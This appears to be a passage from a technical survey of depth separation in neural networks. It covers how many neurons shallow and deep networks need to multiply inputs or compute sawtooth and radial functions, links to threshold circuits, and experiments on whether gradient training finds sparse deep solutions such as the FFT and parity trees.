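They first show that a fixed number of neurons is enough to approximate a polynomial as closely as desired, as in Chong's result, if the activation function has non-zero Taylor coefficients up to the polynomial's degree. No fixed number is enough for ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear and need more pieces to follow a curve more closely.

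They then state that, for the product of n numbers, the smallest number of neurons in one hidden layer is again exactly 2^n. As stated, this is wrong. Take σ(z) = z² + sin z + cos z, all of whose Taylor coefficients up to degree 4 are non-zero, as the theorem requires. For large z the square dominates, so σ(cz)/c² approaches z² as c grows, with an error of at most √2/c². Two neurons are therefore enough to multiply two numbers:

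uv ≈ [σ(c(u + v)) − σ(c(u − v))] / 4c².

The theorem gives four neurons for n = 2. Its proof assumes that if the error is small everywhere, its Taylor coefficients are small too. That assumption fails here because the error is a tiny, very rapid oscillation, and some of its derivatives at zero are large.

We can still prove an exponential bound by smoothing away the oscillations. We replace the network's output at each point with a smooth, symmetric weighted average over a small neighbourhood. This turns each neuron into another smooth function of the same weighted sum and leaves the product unchanged, because the product is linear in each variable. The averaged error and its derivatives up to order n shrink with ε, so the smoothed network's terms of degree n approach x₁⋯xₙ.

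The next step, for even n, is to differentiate by every set of n/2 variables. The derivatives approach the products of the remaining n/2 variables, and there are n!/((n/2)!)² such products. Every derivative is a linear combination of the same m functions, one for each neuron, so m must be at least the number of products. For n = 32, one hidden layer needs at least 601,080,390 neurons. Rolnick and Tegmark give the same figure as a weaker bound for activation functions with some zero Taylor coefficients. The smoothing argument extends it to any continuous activation function, with or without biases.

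### Other polynomials

Rolnick and Tegmark also generalise the theorem to monomials with repeated variables, x₁^r₁ ⋯ xₙ^rₙ. One hidden layer needs

(r₁ + 1)(r₂ + 1)⋯(rₙ + 1)

neurons for agreement of Taylor series. Multiplying r copies of the same variable involves r signs, but the sum ±x ± x … ± x takes only r + 1 different values, so many of the neurons coincide. A deep network needs at most Σ(7⌈log₂ rᵢ⌉ + 4) neurons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It raises each variable to its power by repeated squaring, using three neurons for a square and four for a product, and then multiplies the results. For the product of ten cubes, the two counts are 1,048,576 and 180.

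A single variable offers much less to gain. In one hidden layer, x^1000 takes 1,001 neurons, while repeated squaring takes at most 70.

For a sum of c monomials, one hidden layer provably needs at least 1/c of the neurons it would need for whichever monomial requires the most on its own. A deep network needs at most the sum of the neurons that each monomial requires separately. If a polynomial has a thousand terms and one of them is the product of 32 variables, one hidden layer still needs at least about 4.3 million neurons. The number of terms has to be restricted because, when the degree grows with n, most polynomials have so many coefficients that they need exponentially many neurons at any depth.

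The theorem matters for practical networks only if the functions they compute contain products of many variables, for example because they are compositions of many simple steps. The number of neurons needed in one hidden layer grows exponentially with the degree of the monomial. A product of four variables takes 16 neurons in one hidden layer and 12 in a tree, however many other variables the polynomial has, so a Hamiltonian with a million such terms needs at most 16 million neurons in one hidden layer. Low degree therefore keeps a network small and means that flattening it adds relatively few neurons. Lin and colleagues write that the theorem "helps explain why many useful neural networks cannot be efficiently flattened", since polynomials approximate many real-world functions well, but they argue from physics for polynomials of degree 2 to 4.

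### What a second hidden layer does

A network with more than one hidden layer but fewer than log₂ n can multiply its inputs in groups. For n = 16, one hidden layer takes 65,536 neurons. With two hidden layers, the first multiplies four groups of four, using 4 × 16 = 64 neurons, and the second multiplies the four results using 16 more, for a total of 80. With four hidden layers, the network can multiply in pairs at each layer, which takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 60 neurons.

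Multiplying a group of three numbers takes eight neurons and replaces the three with one, so it uses four neurons for each number removed, the same as multiplying a pair. Three hidden layers with a total of 60 neurons are enough to multiply 16 numbers if the groups include both pairs and triples. The first layer reduces the 16 numbers to six, the second reduces the six to two, and the third multiplies the remaining two.

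With k hidden layers and groups of equal size n^(1/k), the number of neurons grows like

n^((k−1)/k) · 2^(n^(1/k)).

Rolnick and Tegmark calculate that the best group size increases slowly from one layer to the next. Their rule of thumb for keeping layers to about a thousand neurons, or 2^10, is to choose k so that n^(1/k) is at most 10, which means about log₁₀ n hidden layers. They derive the rule from the bound but leave out the bound's first factor. For 1,000 inputs, the rule gives three hidden layers, but the first would need 102,400 neurons to multiply 100 groups of ten.

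They conjectured that grouping is essentially optimal, so that the number of neurons with k hidden layers must grow like 2^(c·n^(1/k)) for some constant c. This is false for two or more hidden layers, because a network with two hidden layers can turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms.

1. For any number t, the product (1 + tx₁)(1 + tx₂)⋯(1 + txₙ) is a polynomial of degree n in t, and its coefficient of tⁿ is x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The values at n + 1 different choices of t determine the polynomial, so x₁x₂⋯xₙ is a weighted sum of those n + 1 values.
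2. For small inputs, the logarithm of the product is log(1 + tx₁) + … + log(1 + txₙ), in which each term depends on only one variable. Rolnick and Tegmark prove that n + 1 neurons can match any polynomial of degree n in one variable, and that their incoming weights needn't depend on the polynomial. So n(n + 1) neurons in the first hidden layer provide the logarithms, up to terms of degree above n, for all the values of t at once.
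3. The second hidden layer takes the exponential of each of the n + 1 sums. This is again a function of one variable, so each takes n + 1 neurons, or (n + 1)² in total.
4. The output combines the results with the weights from step 1.

The Taylor series of this network agrees with x₁x₂⋯xₙ up to degree n, so rescaling makes it as accurate as desired. It has (n + 1)(2n + 1) neurons, and its synapse count grows like n⁴. For 16 inputs it needs 561 neurons, while the grouped network needs 80. For 400 inputs it needs 321,201, while the best grouping in two hidden layers needs about 11 million. Extra layers can pass values along unchanged, so the number of neurons also stays polynomial in n for every larger k.

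For products, the entire exponential gap lies between one hidden layer and two. Flattening the tree to two hidden layers multiplies its neuron count by at most about n/2. The first hidden layer also provided most of the saving in the FFT. Showing an exponential gap at every depth requires other functions, such as those *Every Layer Counts* (2026) uses to prove it for ReLU networks.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026) use the same logarithm method in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* to show that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute certain products to any fixed number of bits, though ReLU networks of polynomial width need nearly n layers to compute them exactly. According to *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (Blanchard and Bennouna, 2020), even two hidden layers of ReLU neurons can multiply n numbers between 0 and 1 to a fixed accuracy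 ε with about n^(3/2)·ε^(−1/2)·log(1/ε) neurons.

### Depth reduction in arithmetic circuits

Complexity theorists study a similar trade-off in arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply. One gate can multiply any number of inputs, so x₁⋯xₙ takes one gate, and the interesting cases are polynomials with many terms. *The Chasm at Depth Four, and Tensor Rank* (2016) recounts that any circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d has an equivalent of polynomial size with depth proportional to log d, and another with four levels and size s^(O(√d)). The square root comes from splitting products of d factors into about √d groups of √d, as in the network with two hidden layers. *Progress on Polynomial Identity Testing* (2014) then replaces each product of *a* factors with 2^(*a*−1) powers of sums, which turns the circuit into a neural network with the activation function z^*a*. For general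 polynomials, nobody knows whether the exponent √d is necessary. A proof that some polynomial needs an exponent growing faster than √d at depth four would show that it has no small circuit of any depth.

### Training networks to multiply 20 numbers

Rolnick and Tegmark tested their conjecture by training fully connected tanh networks, with varying widths and numbers of hidden layers, to multiply 20 numbers drawn at random from between 0 and 2. Training minimised the average absolute difference between the output and the true product. They compared the errors with the curve n^((k−1)/k)·2^(n^(1/k)), where k is the number of hidden layers. For n = 20, the curve gives a width of about a million for one hidden layer, 99 for two and 48 for three. They report that the width needed for a good approximation falls rapidly as layers are added, in agreement with the curve.

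They chose the range from 0 to 2 to keep the output at a manageable size, since each input then averages 1 and so does the product. But a typical product is much smaller than the average. The logarithm of an input averages ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307, so the logarithm of the product averages about −6.14, corresponding to a product of about 0.002. Only 7% of the products exceed 1, but they account for about 95% of the average. Products above 100 occur about once in 700 samples and account for about 40% of the average. The largest possible product is 2^20, or about a million.

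A network that always returns 0 therefore has an average error of exactly 1, although it is within 0.01 of the right answer 61% of the time. The error comes mostly from rare samples in which most of the inputs are large, so a network has to do well on those to reduce the average much below 1. How well it multiplies typical inputs hardly affects the measured error, which is also noisy because the standard deviation of the product is about 18.

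There are other reasons the experiment can't confirm the conjecture. The conjecture is about how the number of neurons grows with n, but the experiment used only n = 20. ReLU networks gave similar results, even though no fixed number of ReLU neurons achieves arbitrary accuracy, so the pattern doesn't depend on the Taylor coefficients in the theorem. And when a network of a given size performs badly, training may have missed weights that would have worked.

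## How much of the gap remains for ReLU networks and when small errors are allowed?

A network with one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers if its activation function is smooth and the error has to shrink towards zero. Practical networks often use ReLU neurons, and their users tolerate some error. Under those conditions, multiplication takes far fewer neurons, and the best evidence that depth helps comes from other functions.

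### Products with a permitted error

The benefit of allowing small errors depends on the inputs. If they are bits, one ReLU neuron computes their product exactly. If they are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, each has a mean square of 1/3, so the product of n inputs has a mean square of 3^(−n). For n = 32 this is about 5 × 10^(−16), so a network with no neurons that always returns 0 has a root-mean-square error of about 2 × 10^(−8).

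Returning 0 doesn't work when the inputs are positive and bounded away from zero. For example, the product of 32 numbers between 1/2 and 2 can be anywhere from 2^(−32) to 2^32. Two hidden layers of ReLU neurons can still compute it to within 1% by adding the numbers' logarithms, as smooth neurons can.

1. For each input, 40 neurons in the first hidden layer approximate ln x by 40 straight pieces, with an error of at most 0.000156. The 32 errors add up to less than 0.005.
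2. The sum of the logarithms lies between −22.2 and 22.2. In the second hidden layer, 222 neurons approximate the exponential function by straight pieces of length 0.2, which adds a relative error of about 0.5%.

The network has 32 × 40 + 222 = 1,502 neurons. For a fixed relative error, the number of neurons grows like n^1.5, because each of the n logarithms needs about √n pieces to keep the total error constant. This construction doesn't give a small network with one hidden layer, but the exponential lower bound for one hidden layer applies only as the error goes to zero.

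### Exact products

ReLU networks that have to be exact need many layers. Krishnan and Mossel study products of n factors in which the bit xᵢ selects one of two values for the ith factor, for example 1 or the square root of the ith prime. A deep network can multiply in one factor at a time. If a is the product so far, and the next factor is θ₀ when x = 0 and θ₁ when x = 1, the new product is

max(0, aθ₀ − Mx) + max(0, aθ₁ − M(1 − x)),

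where M is a large constant. For x = 0 the second term vanishes and the first is aθ₀. For x = 1 the first vanishes and the second is aθ₁. This takes n hidden layers with two neurons each, provided that every layer can read its bit directly from the input.

The lower bound comes from counting paths through the network. A ReLU neuron either passes on the number it receives or outputs 0. The network's output for any input bits is therefore a sum over paths from the inputs and biases to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and its input is not 0, and contributes 0 otherwise. With h hidden layers of width w, where w is at least n, there are about w^(h+1) paths. So the output for every input is a sum of some of the same roughly w^(h+1) numbers.

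The 2^n possible products are square roots of different products of primes, and by a classical theorem, none of them is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. Generating all of them takes at least 2^n numbers, so w^(h+1) must be at least about 2^n. For 100 factors, a network with one hidden layer needs about 2^50 neurons, or 10^15, while a network with nine hidden layers needs about a thousand in each.

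Rounding the answer removes this requirement. Krishnan and Mossel's constant-depth threshold circuits for rounded products have size polynomial in both n and the number of bits. ReLU networks can match them because two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate. For whole numbers z, max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A shallow network of polynomial size can therefore be accurate to n² bits. The exponential bound applies only to networks that compute the answer exactly.

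### Exact flattening to two hidden layers

Some ReLU networks have no exact equivalent with one hidden layer, whatever its size. One example is a network that computes max(0, x, y). The graph of this function has three creases, which run along rays from the origin. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron produces a crease along an entire straight line, with the same change of slope everywhere on it. No sum of such neurons can make a crease that ends at the origin.

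Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers can reproduce every ReLU network exactly. This disproves a 2021 conjecture by Christoph Hertrich and co-authors about computing the maximum of n numbers. Deep networks do this as a knockout tournament, with one hidden layer for each of the log₂ n rounds, and the conjecture was that all these layers are necessary. The two-layer construction needs fractional weights. With whole-number weights the conjecture is true, as the 2026 paper recounts.

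For six numbers, the tournament takes 17 neurons in three hidden layers, with three for each comparison and two to carry a number through a round it sits out. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 neurons, 3.4 times as many in total. For N numbers, *Two hidden layers suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a network whose second hidden layer has width 2^(O(N log N)), while the tournament needs only about 3N neurons. Nobody has proved that computing the maximum with two hidden layers requires this many neurons, and the lower bound is only quadratic.

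For another function, removing one hidden layer makes exponential width unavoidable. In *Every Layer Counts*, Itay Safran constructs a function of d inputs between −1 and 1 that a network with three hidden layers of polynomial width computes exactly. He proves that any exact network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in the first. The function looks like max(0, x, y) near each of 2^(d−1) points, so each point must lie on the crease of at least one neuron in the first hidden layer. These creases are flat, and he places the points so that no flat crease passes through more than d of them.

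But this function is, up to a slight distortion, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), which is zero on all but about 1/d! of the cube. With ten inputs, a network that always returns 0 is exactly right at all but about one in 3.6 million random points. A lower bound on average error needs a function that varies over most of its domain.

### A sawtooth from folding

Matus Telgarsky used such a function in 2016. It starts from the tent map,

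t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2),

which takes two neurons. Between x = 0 and x = 1 it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. Whatever the later layers draw then appears twice, once forwards and once in mirror image. Applying t ten times gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 1,024 straight pieces, from 20 neurons in ten hidden layers. In a single hidden layer each neuron adds at most one kink, so 1,024 pieces need at least 1,023 neurons.

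Allowing a small average error doesn't help the flat network much. The best straight-line fit to one tooth is the constant 1/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/12. A network with 256 neurons in one hidden layer has at most 256 kinks, so its output is a straight line over at least half of the 512 teeth. Its mean squared error over the whole interval is therefore at least 1/24.

Intermediate depths save nearly as many neurons as the full ten layers. A sawtooth with p pieces takes p neurons in one hidden layer, and composing it with one of q pieces gives pq pieces. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons therefore produce 1,024 pieces with 64 neurons. Five layers of four neurons use 20 in total, the same as ten layers of two. With k equal layers the count is k·1024^(1/k), the same formula as for the FFT's synapses per sample with k factors.

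The gap can be exponential only if the number of layers in the deep network grows. A layer of w neurons can cut each existing piece into at most w + 1 parts, so h hidden layers produce at most (w + 1)^h pieces. Applying the tent map k² times gives 2^(k²) pieces, so a network with k hidden layers needs a width of at least 2^k − 1 to produce as many. For k = 10, the deep network has 200 neurons in 100 hidden layers, and any network with ten hidden layers needs at least 10,230 neurons.

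The sawtooth gives only a polynomial gap between two neighbouring fixed depths. For example, flattening the network with two hidden layers to one roughly squares the width, from 32 to 1,024. An exponential gap between fixed depths requires functions of many inputs.

### One hidden layer against two

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found the first such gap for ReLU networks in 2016. Their function depends approximately only on the distance |x| from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with polynomially many neurons. The first layer approximates the squares x₁², …, x_d² separately, and the second approximates an oscillating function of their sum, |x|². A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons, however large its weights are.

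The reason is that a neuron in a single hidden layer depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs, so it varies in one direction and is constant in all perpendicular directions. If we decompose both functions into waves, the neuron contains only waves that travel in its own direction, while the target contains equal amounts in every direction. A space of d dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a polynomial number of neurons covers a negligible share of them.

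Eldan and Shamir measured the error under an unusual probability distribution, chosen to suit the proof, that produces very distant points relatively often. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) uses ordinary Gaussian inputs and the function sin(4π√d·|x|²), but has to limit the size of the weights. If all weights and biases are at most a constant times d, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 2^(d/4)/d² neurons to reach a small fixed error, while one with two hidden layers needs at most on the order of d^3.5.

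If constants are ignored, these bounds show no gap at d = 100, where the first is about 3,400 and the second is 10 million. A gap appears by d = 200, where they are 28 billion and 113 million. The function also varies quickly. The sine completes about 2.8d cycles, or 283 at d = 100, between typical points whose values of |x|² differ by one standard deviation.

### A gap at every depth

For ten years, researchers had exponential gaps between two fixed depths only for one hidden layer against more. Safran extended them to every depth in August 2026. For every number of hidden layers h ≥ 1 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, he constructs a function with values between 0 and 1 and a distribution of inputs such that:

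- a network with h + 1 hidden layers, each of width at most a constant times d⁴, computes the function exactly;
- every network with h hidden layers of width at most 2^d/(2dh) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

Always answering 1/2 gives an error of 1/12, so the shallower network removes at most half of that error. The constants in the proof give a width of about 11d⁴ for the deeper network, or about a billion neurons per layer for d = 100 inputs. If that network has ten hidden layers, removing one requires a width of more than 7 × 10^26.

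The proof generalises the argument about teeth. It starts with a single tooth, the function max(0, 1 − |x₁|) on a d-dimensional cube, which no network without a hidden layer can approximate with an error below 1/12. Each additional hidden layer replaces the current function with 2^d smaller copies of itself, just as the tent map makes two copies.

The easiest way to make copies is to shift and magnify each input separately, which places one copy around each corner of a cube and takes only a few neurons per input. But the corners line up, so a single neuron's crease can cut through half of the copies, and a shallow network might handle them all with few neurons. Safran therefore moves each corner slightly so that no flat crease can meet more than d copies. Most of the 11d⁴ neurons compute these displacements.

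Now take a network with h hidden layers of width w.

1. The creases of its first hidden layer meet at most wd of the 2^d copies.
2. On every other copy, each neuron in that layer is either always active or always inactive. The layer is then just an affine map, which the next layer can absorb.
3. On those copies the network has, in effect, h − 1 hidden layers, and it faces the function from the previous stage. Repeating the argument h times gives an error of at least (1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^h.
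4. If w is at most 2^d/(2dh), the factor in brackets is at least 1 − 1/(2h), and its hth power is at least 1/2. The error is therefore at least 1/24.

The weakness is that the copies have to be tiny. Some sets of d + 1 displaced corners lie extremely close to a common hyperplane, so a crease could meet all the copies there if they were larger. The copies' sides shrink like 2^(−C·d³) at each stage, for some constant C, and the function becomes correspondingly steep. Safran then stretches the inputs until the slope is at most 1, which puts all the data at least 2^(c·h·d³) from the origin, for another constant c.

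For h = 1 the data then fill cubes with sides of length 8. Once the coordinates exceed 2^56, standard 64-bit floating-point numbers are at least 16 apart, so they can't locate a point within such a cube. The theorem is about exact real numbers, and an ordinary program couldn't run the example for more than a few inputs.

### Distance, slope and accuracy

In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks: What Is Actually Being Separated?* (2019), Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that one can trade the data's distance from the origin, the function's slope and the required accuracy against each other. Replacing f(x) by f(x/a) multiplies the distance by a and divides the slope by a, and a network can make the same change by dividing its first-layer weights by a. Multiplying the output by a constant multiplies both the slope and the errors by that constant. A small slope or a small domain therefore means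 little unless the other two quantities are also fixed.

A fairer measure is RL/I, where R is the largest distance of the data from the origin, L is the largest slope and I is the difference between the highest and lowest output. Rescaling the inputs or outputs doesn't change it. For Gaussian inputs, the table uses the typical distance √d for R and the slope at that distance for L.

| Function | Hidden layers that suffice | Hidden layers that need many more neurons | RL/I |
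|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth with 2^k pieces | k | 1 | 2^k |
| Sine of Bortolotto and colleagues | 2 | 1 | about 13·d^1.5 |
| Exact function in *Every Layer Counts* | 3 | 2 | at most 2d |
| Hierarchy in *Every Layer Counts* | h + 1 | h | 2^(constant·h·d³) |

The exact function has a small RL/I, but the theorem about it doesn't rule out good approximations. For approximation beyond one hidden layer, the only exponential gaps between fixed depths involve functions with an exponential RL/I.

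One hidden layer can be enough when the function being approximated has bounded slope. Safran reports that Daniel Hsu and co-authors proved in 2021 that, if the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, a network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any such function to any fixed accuracy.

We can see why by writing the function as a sum of products of cosines, cos(πk₁(x₁ + 1)/2) ⋯ cos(πk_d(x_d + 1)/2), where the kᵢ are whole numbers. Products with large kᵢ are steep, so a function of slope at most 1 can't contain much of them. Those with k₁² + … + k_d² of at least 10 contribute at most 4/(10π²) ≈ 0.0405 to the mean square, so leaving them out gives a mean squared error below Safran's 1/24. Each remaining product involves at most nine inputs, and trigonometric identities turn it into a sum of at most 256 cosines, each of a single weighted sum. One hidden layer can approximate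 all of these cosines.

The number of waves grows like d⁹, which is polynomial but still gives more than 1.9 trillion waves for 100 inputs. The exponent is proportional to the square of the slope divided by the permitted mean squared error, so the number of waves is already exponential if the slope grows like √d. In the Gaussian example the slope grows faster, like d, so this argument doesn't conflict with it.

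A bounded slope makes one hidden layer sufficient for inputs spread evenly over the cube, but not for every distribution. Safran reports that in 2025 he, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant found an exponential gap between one and two hidden layers for a function on the unit ball, with neither the slope nor the error depending on d. The proof requires the shallow network's weights to be at most exponentially large.

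### Why regular functions are hard to separate

A gap at every depth for data at moderate distances would be more convincing. Proving one for most depths would also solve long-standing problems about threshold circuits, whose gates output only 0 or 1. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits with two hidden layers. Even with small weights, the best lower bound on the number of gates grows only like n^1.5. For one hidden layer with weights of any size, the best lower bound grows like n^2.5.

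In 2020, Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir connected the depth of ReLU networks to the depth of threshold circuits. Suppose a regular function has a polynomial-size ReLU network of some fixed depth, but every ReLU network with h hidden layers, where h is at least 3, needs exponential size to approximate it. Then some threshold circuits of fixed depth have no polynomial-size equivalent with h − 2 hidden layers. A function is regular, roughly, if it is bounded and not too steep, nearly all the data lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the data don't bunch up too densely. In outline, the argument assumes the opposite, that such circuits can always be flattened.

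1. Round each input to a number of bits proportional to log d. Because the function is regular, this hardly changes its value on most of the data.
2. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can do on these bits what the deep ReLU network does on the original numbers.
3. By assumption, an equivalent circuit of polynomial size has h − 2 hidden layers.
4. Turn this circuit back into a ReLU network. One hidden layer reads the bits from the inputs, and pairs of ReLU neurons replace the threshold gates, including those at the output. The result has h hidden layers and polynomial size, which contradicts the gap.

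Step 4 fails for Safran's functions. The last of b bits switches between 0 and 1 about 2^b times across the range of an input, so computing it in one hidden layer takes about 2^b neurons, which is polynomial in d if b is proportional to log d. But locating a point in one of Safran's distant cubes takes a number of bits that grows like d³, so the layer that computes them would be exponentially wide.

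Vardi and Shamir proved that, for regular functions, a gap between real-valued networks with three or more hidden layers and deeper ones implies a gap between Boolean circuits. Rolnick and Tegmark had described the questions about real-valued networks and Boolean circuits as independent.

A further obstacle arises from h = 5 upwards. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that most known methods for proving circuit lower bounds would also yield an efficient test that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute functions that, as far as cryptographers know, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If no such test exists, those methods can't prove superpolynomial lower bounds for these circuits.

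The barrier doesn't cover an exponential gap between two and three hidden layers for regular functions. Safran suggests this is the most promising case for finding out whether the exponential distances are necessary.

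## Can training find the small deep solution?

In practice, people find a network's weights by gradient descent. They start from random weights and measure the loss, which is the network's error on examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nye and Saxe tested whether this procedure finds two standard small deep networks, the parity tree and the FFT.

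### Starting near the solution

Nye and Saxe first set the weights by hand so that a tree of sigmoid neurons computed parity by comparing bits in pairs. They then added random noise to the weights and trained the network. With more noise, training started farther from the hand-set solution.

They tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, with similar results. When the noise was small, the error fell to zero. When it was larger, the network didn't learn parity (for 32 bits, after 100,000 batches of 1,000 random inputs each). In a second experiment they supplied the correct wiring by holding at zero every weight that is zero in the solution. Training then tolerated more noise but still failed from typical random starts.

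The FFT experiment was designed as a best case. A linear network's average squared error over all inputs depends only on the difference between its matrix and the Fourier matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, testing the network on the n inputs that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives this error exactly. A lack of training data therefore can't explain a failure.

Many dense networks also compute the DFT exactly, so a low error doesn't show that training has found the sparse solution. With five 32 by 32 factors, you can choose almost any first four and still find a fifth that makes the product correct. Nye and Saxe therefore added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to favour sparse solutions. After training, they set the smallest weights to zero and measured the error again.

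Removing small weights lowered the error in networks that started close to the FFT, so training had found the sparse solution, but removing any weights raised the error in networks that started farther away. Across different sizes, the number of synapses grew like n log n only when training began near the FFT.

The penalty may be partly responsible. For n = 32, each FFT factor has 64 weights of absolute value 1, which add up to 64. A second network computes the same transform with the dense Fourier matrix divided by 16 as its first factor and twice the identity matrix as each of the other four. The absolute values in each of its factors also add up to 64, so the two networks have the same penalty, although the FFT has 320 synapses and the dense version has 1,152. The same tie occurs for every power of 2 and for all the intermediate block sizes. Even a method that always found the lowest penalised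 loss might therefore return the dense version.

Nye and Saxe were left with a puzzle, since deep learning works well on real tasks. They offered three possible explanations:

- Some compositional functions are easy to learn as well as to represent.
- Deep networks work well for another reason, such as removing noise in repeated steps.
- Deep networks rely on special architectures that impose the right compositional structure.

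### Fixing the wiring in advance

For the FFT, imposing the right structure works. Dao and colleagues fixed the positions of the non-zero weights in advance, with two in each row of every factor, and trained only their values. They considered it infeasible to learn the positions too, because whether a weight is zero is a discrete choice.

Dao and colleagues also made all the blocks within a factor share the same weights, as in the FFT. For 1,024 inputs, this leaves 4,092 weights to learn, compared with more than 10 million for ten dense factors. Training also had to find the order of the inputs. At each of the ten steps, it could separate the even positions from the odd ones and could reverse either half, which allows about a billion orders. The researchers gave each of these yes-or-no choices a probability and trained the probabilities along with the weights.

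The loss was the squared difference between the product of the factors and the target matrix. They searched over learning rates and random starts, stopped a run if the root-mean-square error per entry fell below 10^(−4), and reported the lowest error.

| Transform | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 512 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier (DFT) | 0.0000031 | 0.000010 | 0.000080 | 0.000057 |
| Cosine | 0.0000044 | 0.000012 | 0.000031 | 0.000073 |
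| Sine | 0.0000011 | 0.000051 | 0.000036 | 0.000046 |
| Walsh–Hadamard | 0.00000088 | 0.000039 | 0.000061 | 0.000036 |
| Hartley | 0.0000034 | 0.000013 | 0.000045 | 0.000036 |
| Convolution | 0.0000040 | 0.000076 | 0.000063 | 0.019 |
| Legendre | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Random matrix | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The method recovered the first five transforms at every size from 8 to 1,024. (The Hartley transform is a relative of the DFT with real inputs and outputs.) The method recovered convolution, which applies the same weights at every position of a signal, up to 512 inputs. Convolution takes two butterfly products, one for an FFT and one for its inverse.

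Training never recovered the Legendre transform, which uses polynomials instead of waves. The known fast algorithms for that transform take about n log² n steps and split the problem in a more general way than the butterfly pattern does. For the random matrix with 1,024 inputs, the typical entry is 0.031, so the error is as large as if every entry of the product were zero.

Dao and colleagues describe the successful results as accurate to machine precision. But with their scaling, each entry of the DFT matrix for 1,024 inputs has absolute value 0.031, so the error is about 0.2% of an entry's absolute value.

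The fixed pattern specified which numbers each layer combines and which weights repeat, and it limited the possible orders of the inputs. Training then found the twiddle factors and a suitable order, sometimes an unconventional one that also gives an exact FFT. In Nye and Saxe's linear network, training also had to find the positions of the weights.

If the sparse factors are random, another method can find them without gradient descent or a known pattern. Neyshabur and Panigrahy (2013), in *Sparse Matrix Factorization*, studied products of random factors with about d non-zero entries per column, each 1 or −1. Their method computes the correlation between every two rows of the product and rounds it to a whole number. With high probability, the rounded correlations show which outputs share hidden neurons in the last layer. The method then reconstructs that layer, inverts it and repeats these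 steps on the product of the remaining factors. They prove that this works for d up to about n^(1/6) and for up to about √n/d factors, unless a factor is too close to being non-invertible.

The method can't find the FFT. The rows of the Fourier matrix are perpendicular, so all the correlations it needs are zero.

### Why gradients reveal so little about parity

Training can fail even when a network is able to represent the target function. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to predict the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance.

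Their explanation is that the gradient is almost the same for every subset. Let h(x) be the parity function for a subset, with values 1 and −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. The proof for the squared loss takes three steps.

1. The gradient for a weight w is the average over all inputs of (p(x) − h(x)) · ∂p/∂w. The target affects it only through the average of h(x) · ∂p/∂w.
2. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular directions in the space of functions. The averages in step 1, one for each parity, are the components of the single function ∂p/∂w along these directions.
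3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the components add up to the mean square of ∂p/∂w. Let G² be the total of these mean squares over all the weights. There are 2^d parities, so the squared part of the gradient that depends on the target averages at most G²/2^d.

For 30 bits, the informative part of the gradient is typically at most G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from a batch of 1,000 examples introduces a random error of up to about G/32, roughly a thousand times larger. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture, so adding layers doesn't help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) concludes more generally that when the gradient hardly varies with the target, the outcome of training probably won't depend on the target.

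This doesn't make parity hard for every method. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations, finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to d. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, so the argument doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail.

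The argument also concerns a subset chosen at random, while Nye and Saxe always used the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) covers any fixed parity of k bits. It proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a number of steps exponential in k to make any meaningful progress, if it starts from Gaussian random weights and receives Gaussian noise at each training step.

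The gradient is small because it depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether each neuron is active. For a neuron with random Gaussian weights and no bias, the mean square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), so for k = 128 bits the typical correlation is less than 3 × 10^(−7).

The full theorem applies only to much larger problems than Nye and Saxe's. With 100,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, its conditions require about 2,000 bits. It also doesn't cover deep sigmoid networks.

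Different starting weights can make the full parity learnable. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) started a ReLU network with one hidden layer, with each weight set randomly to 1 or −1. Flipping the sign of every input whose weight is −1 turns a neuron's weighted sum into a plain sum and changes the parity at most by a sign. Since the full parity depends only on the plain sum, every neuron correlates noticeably with the parity.

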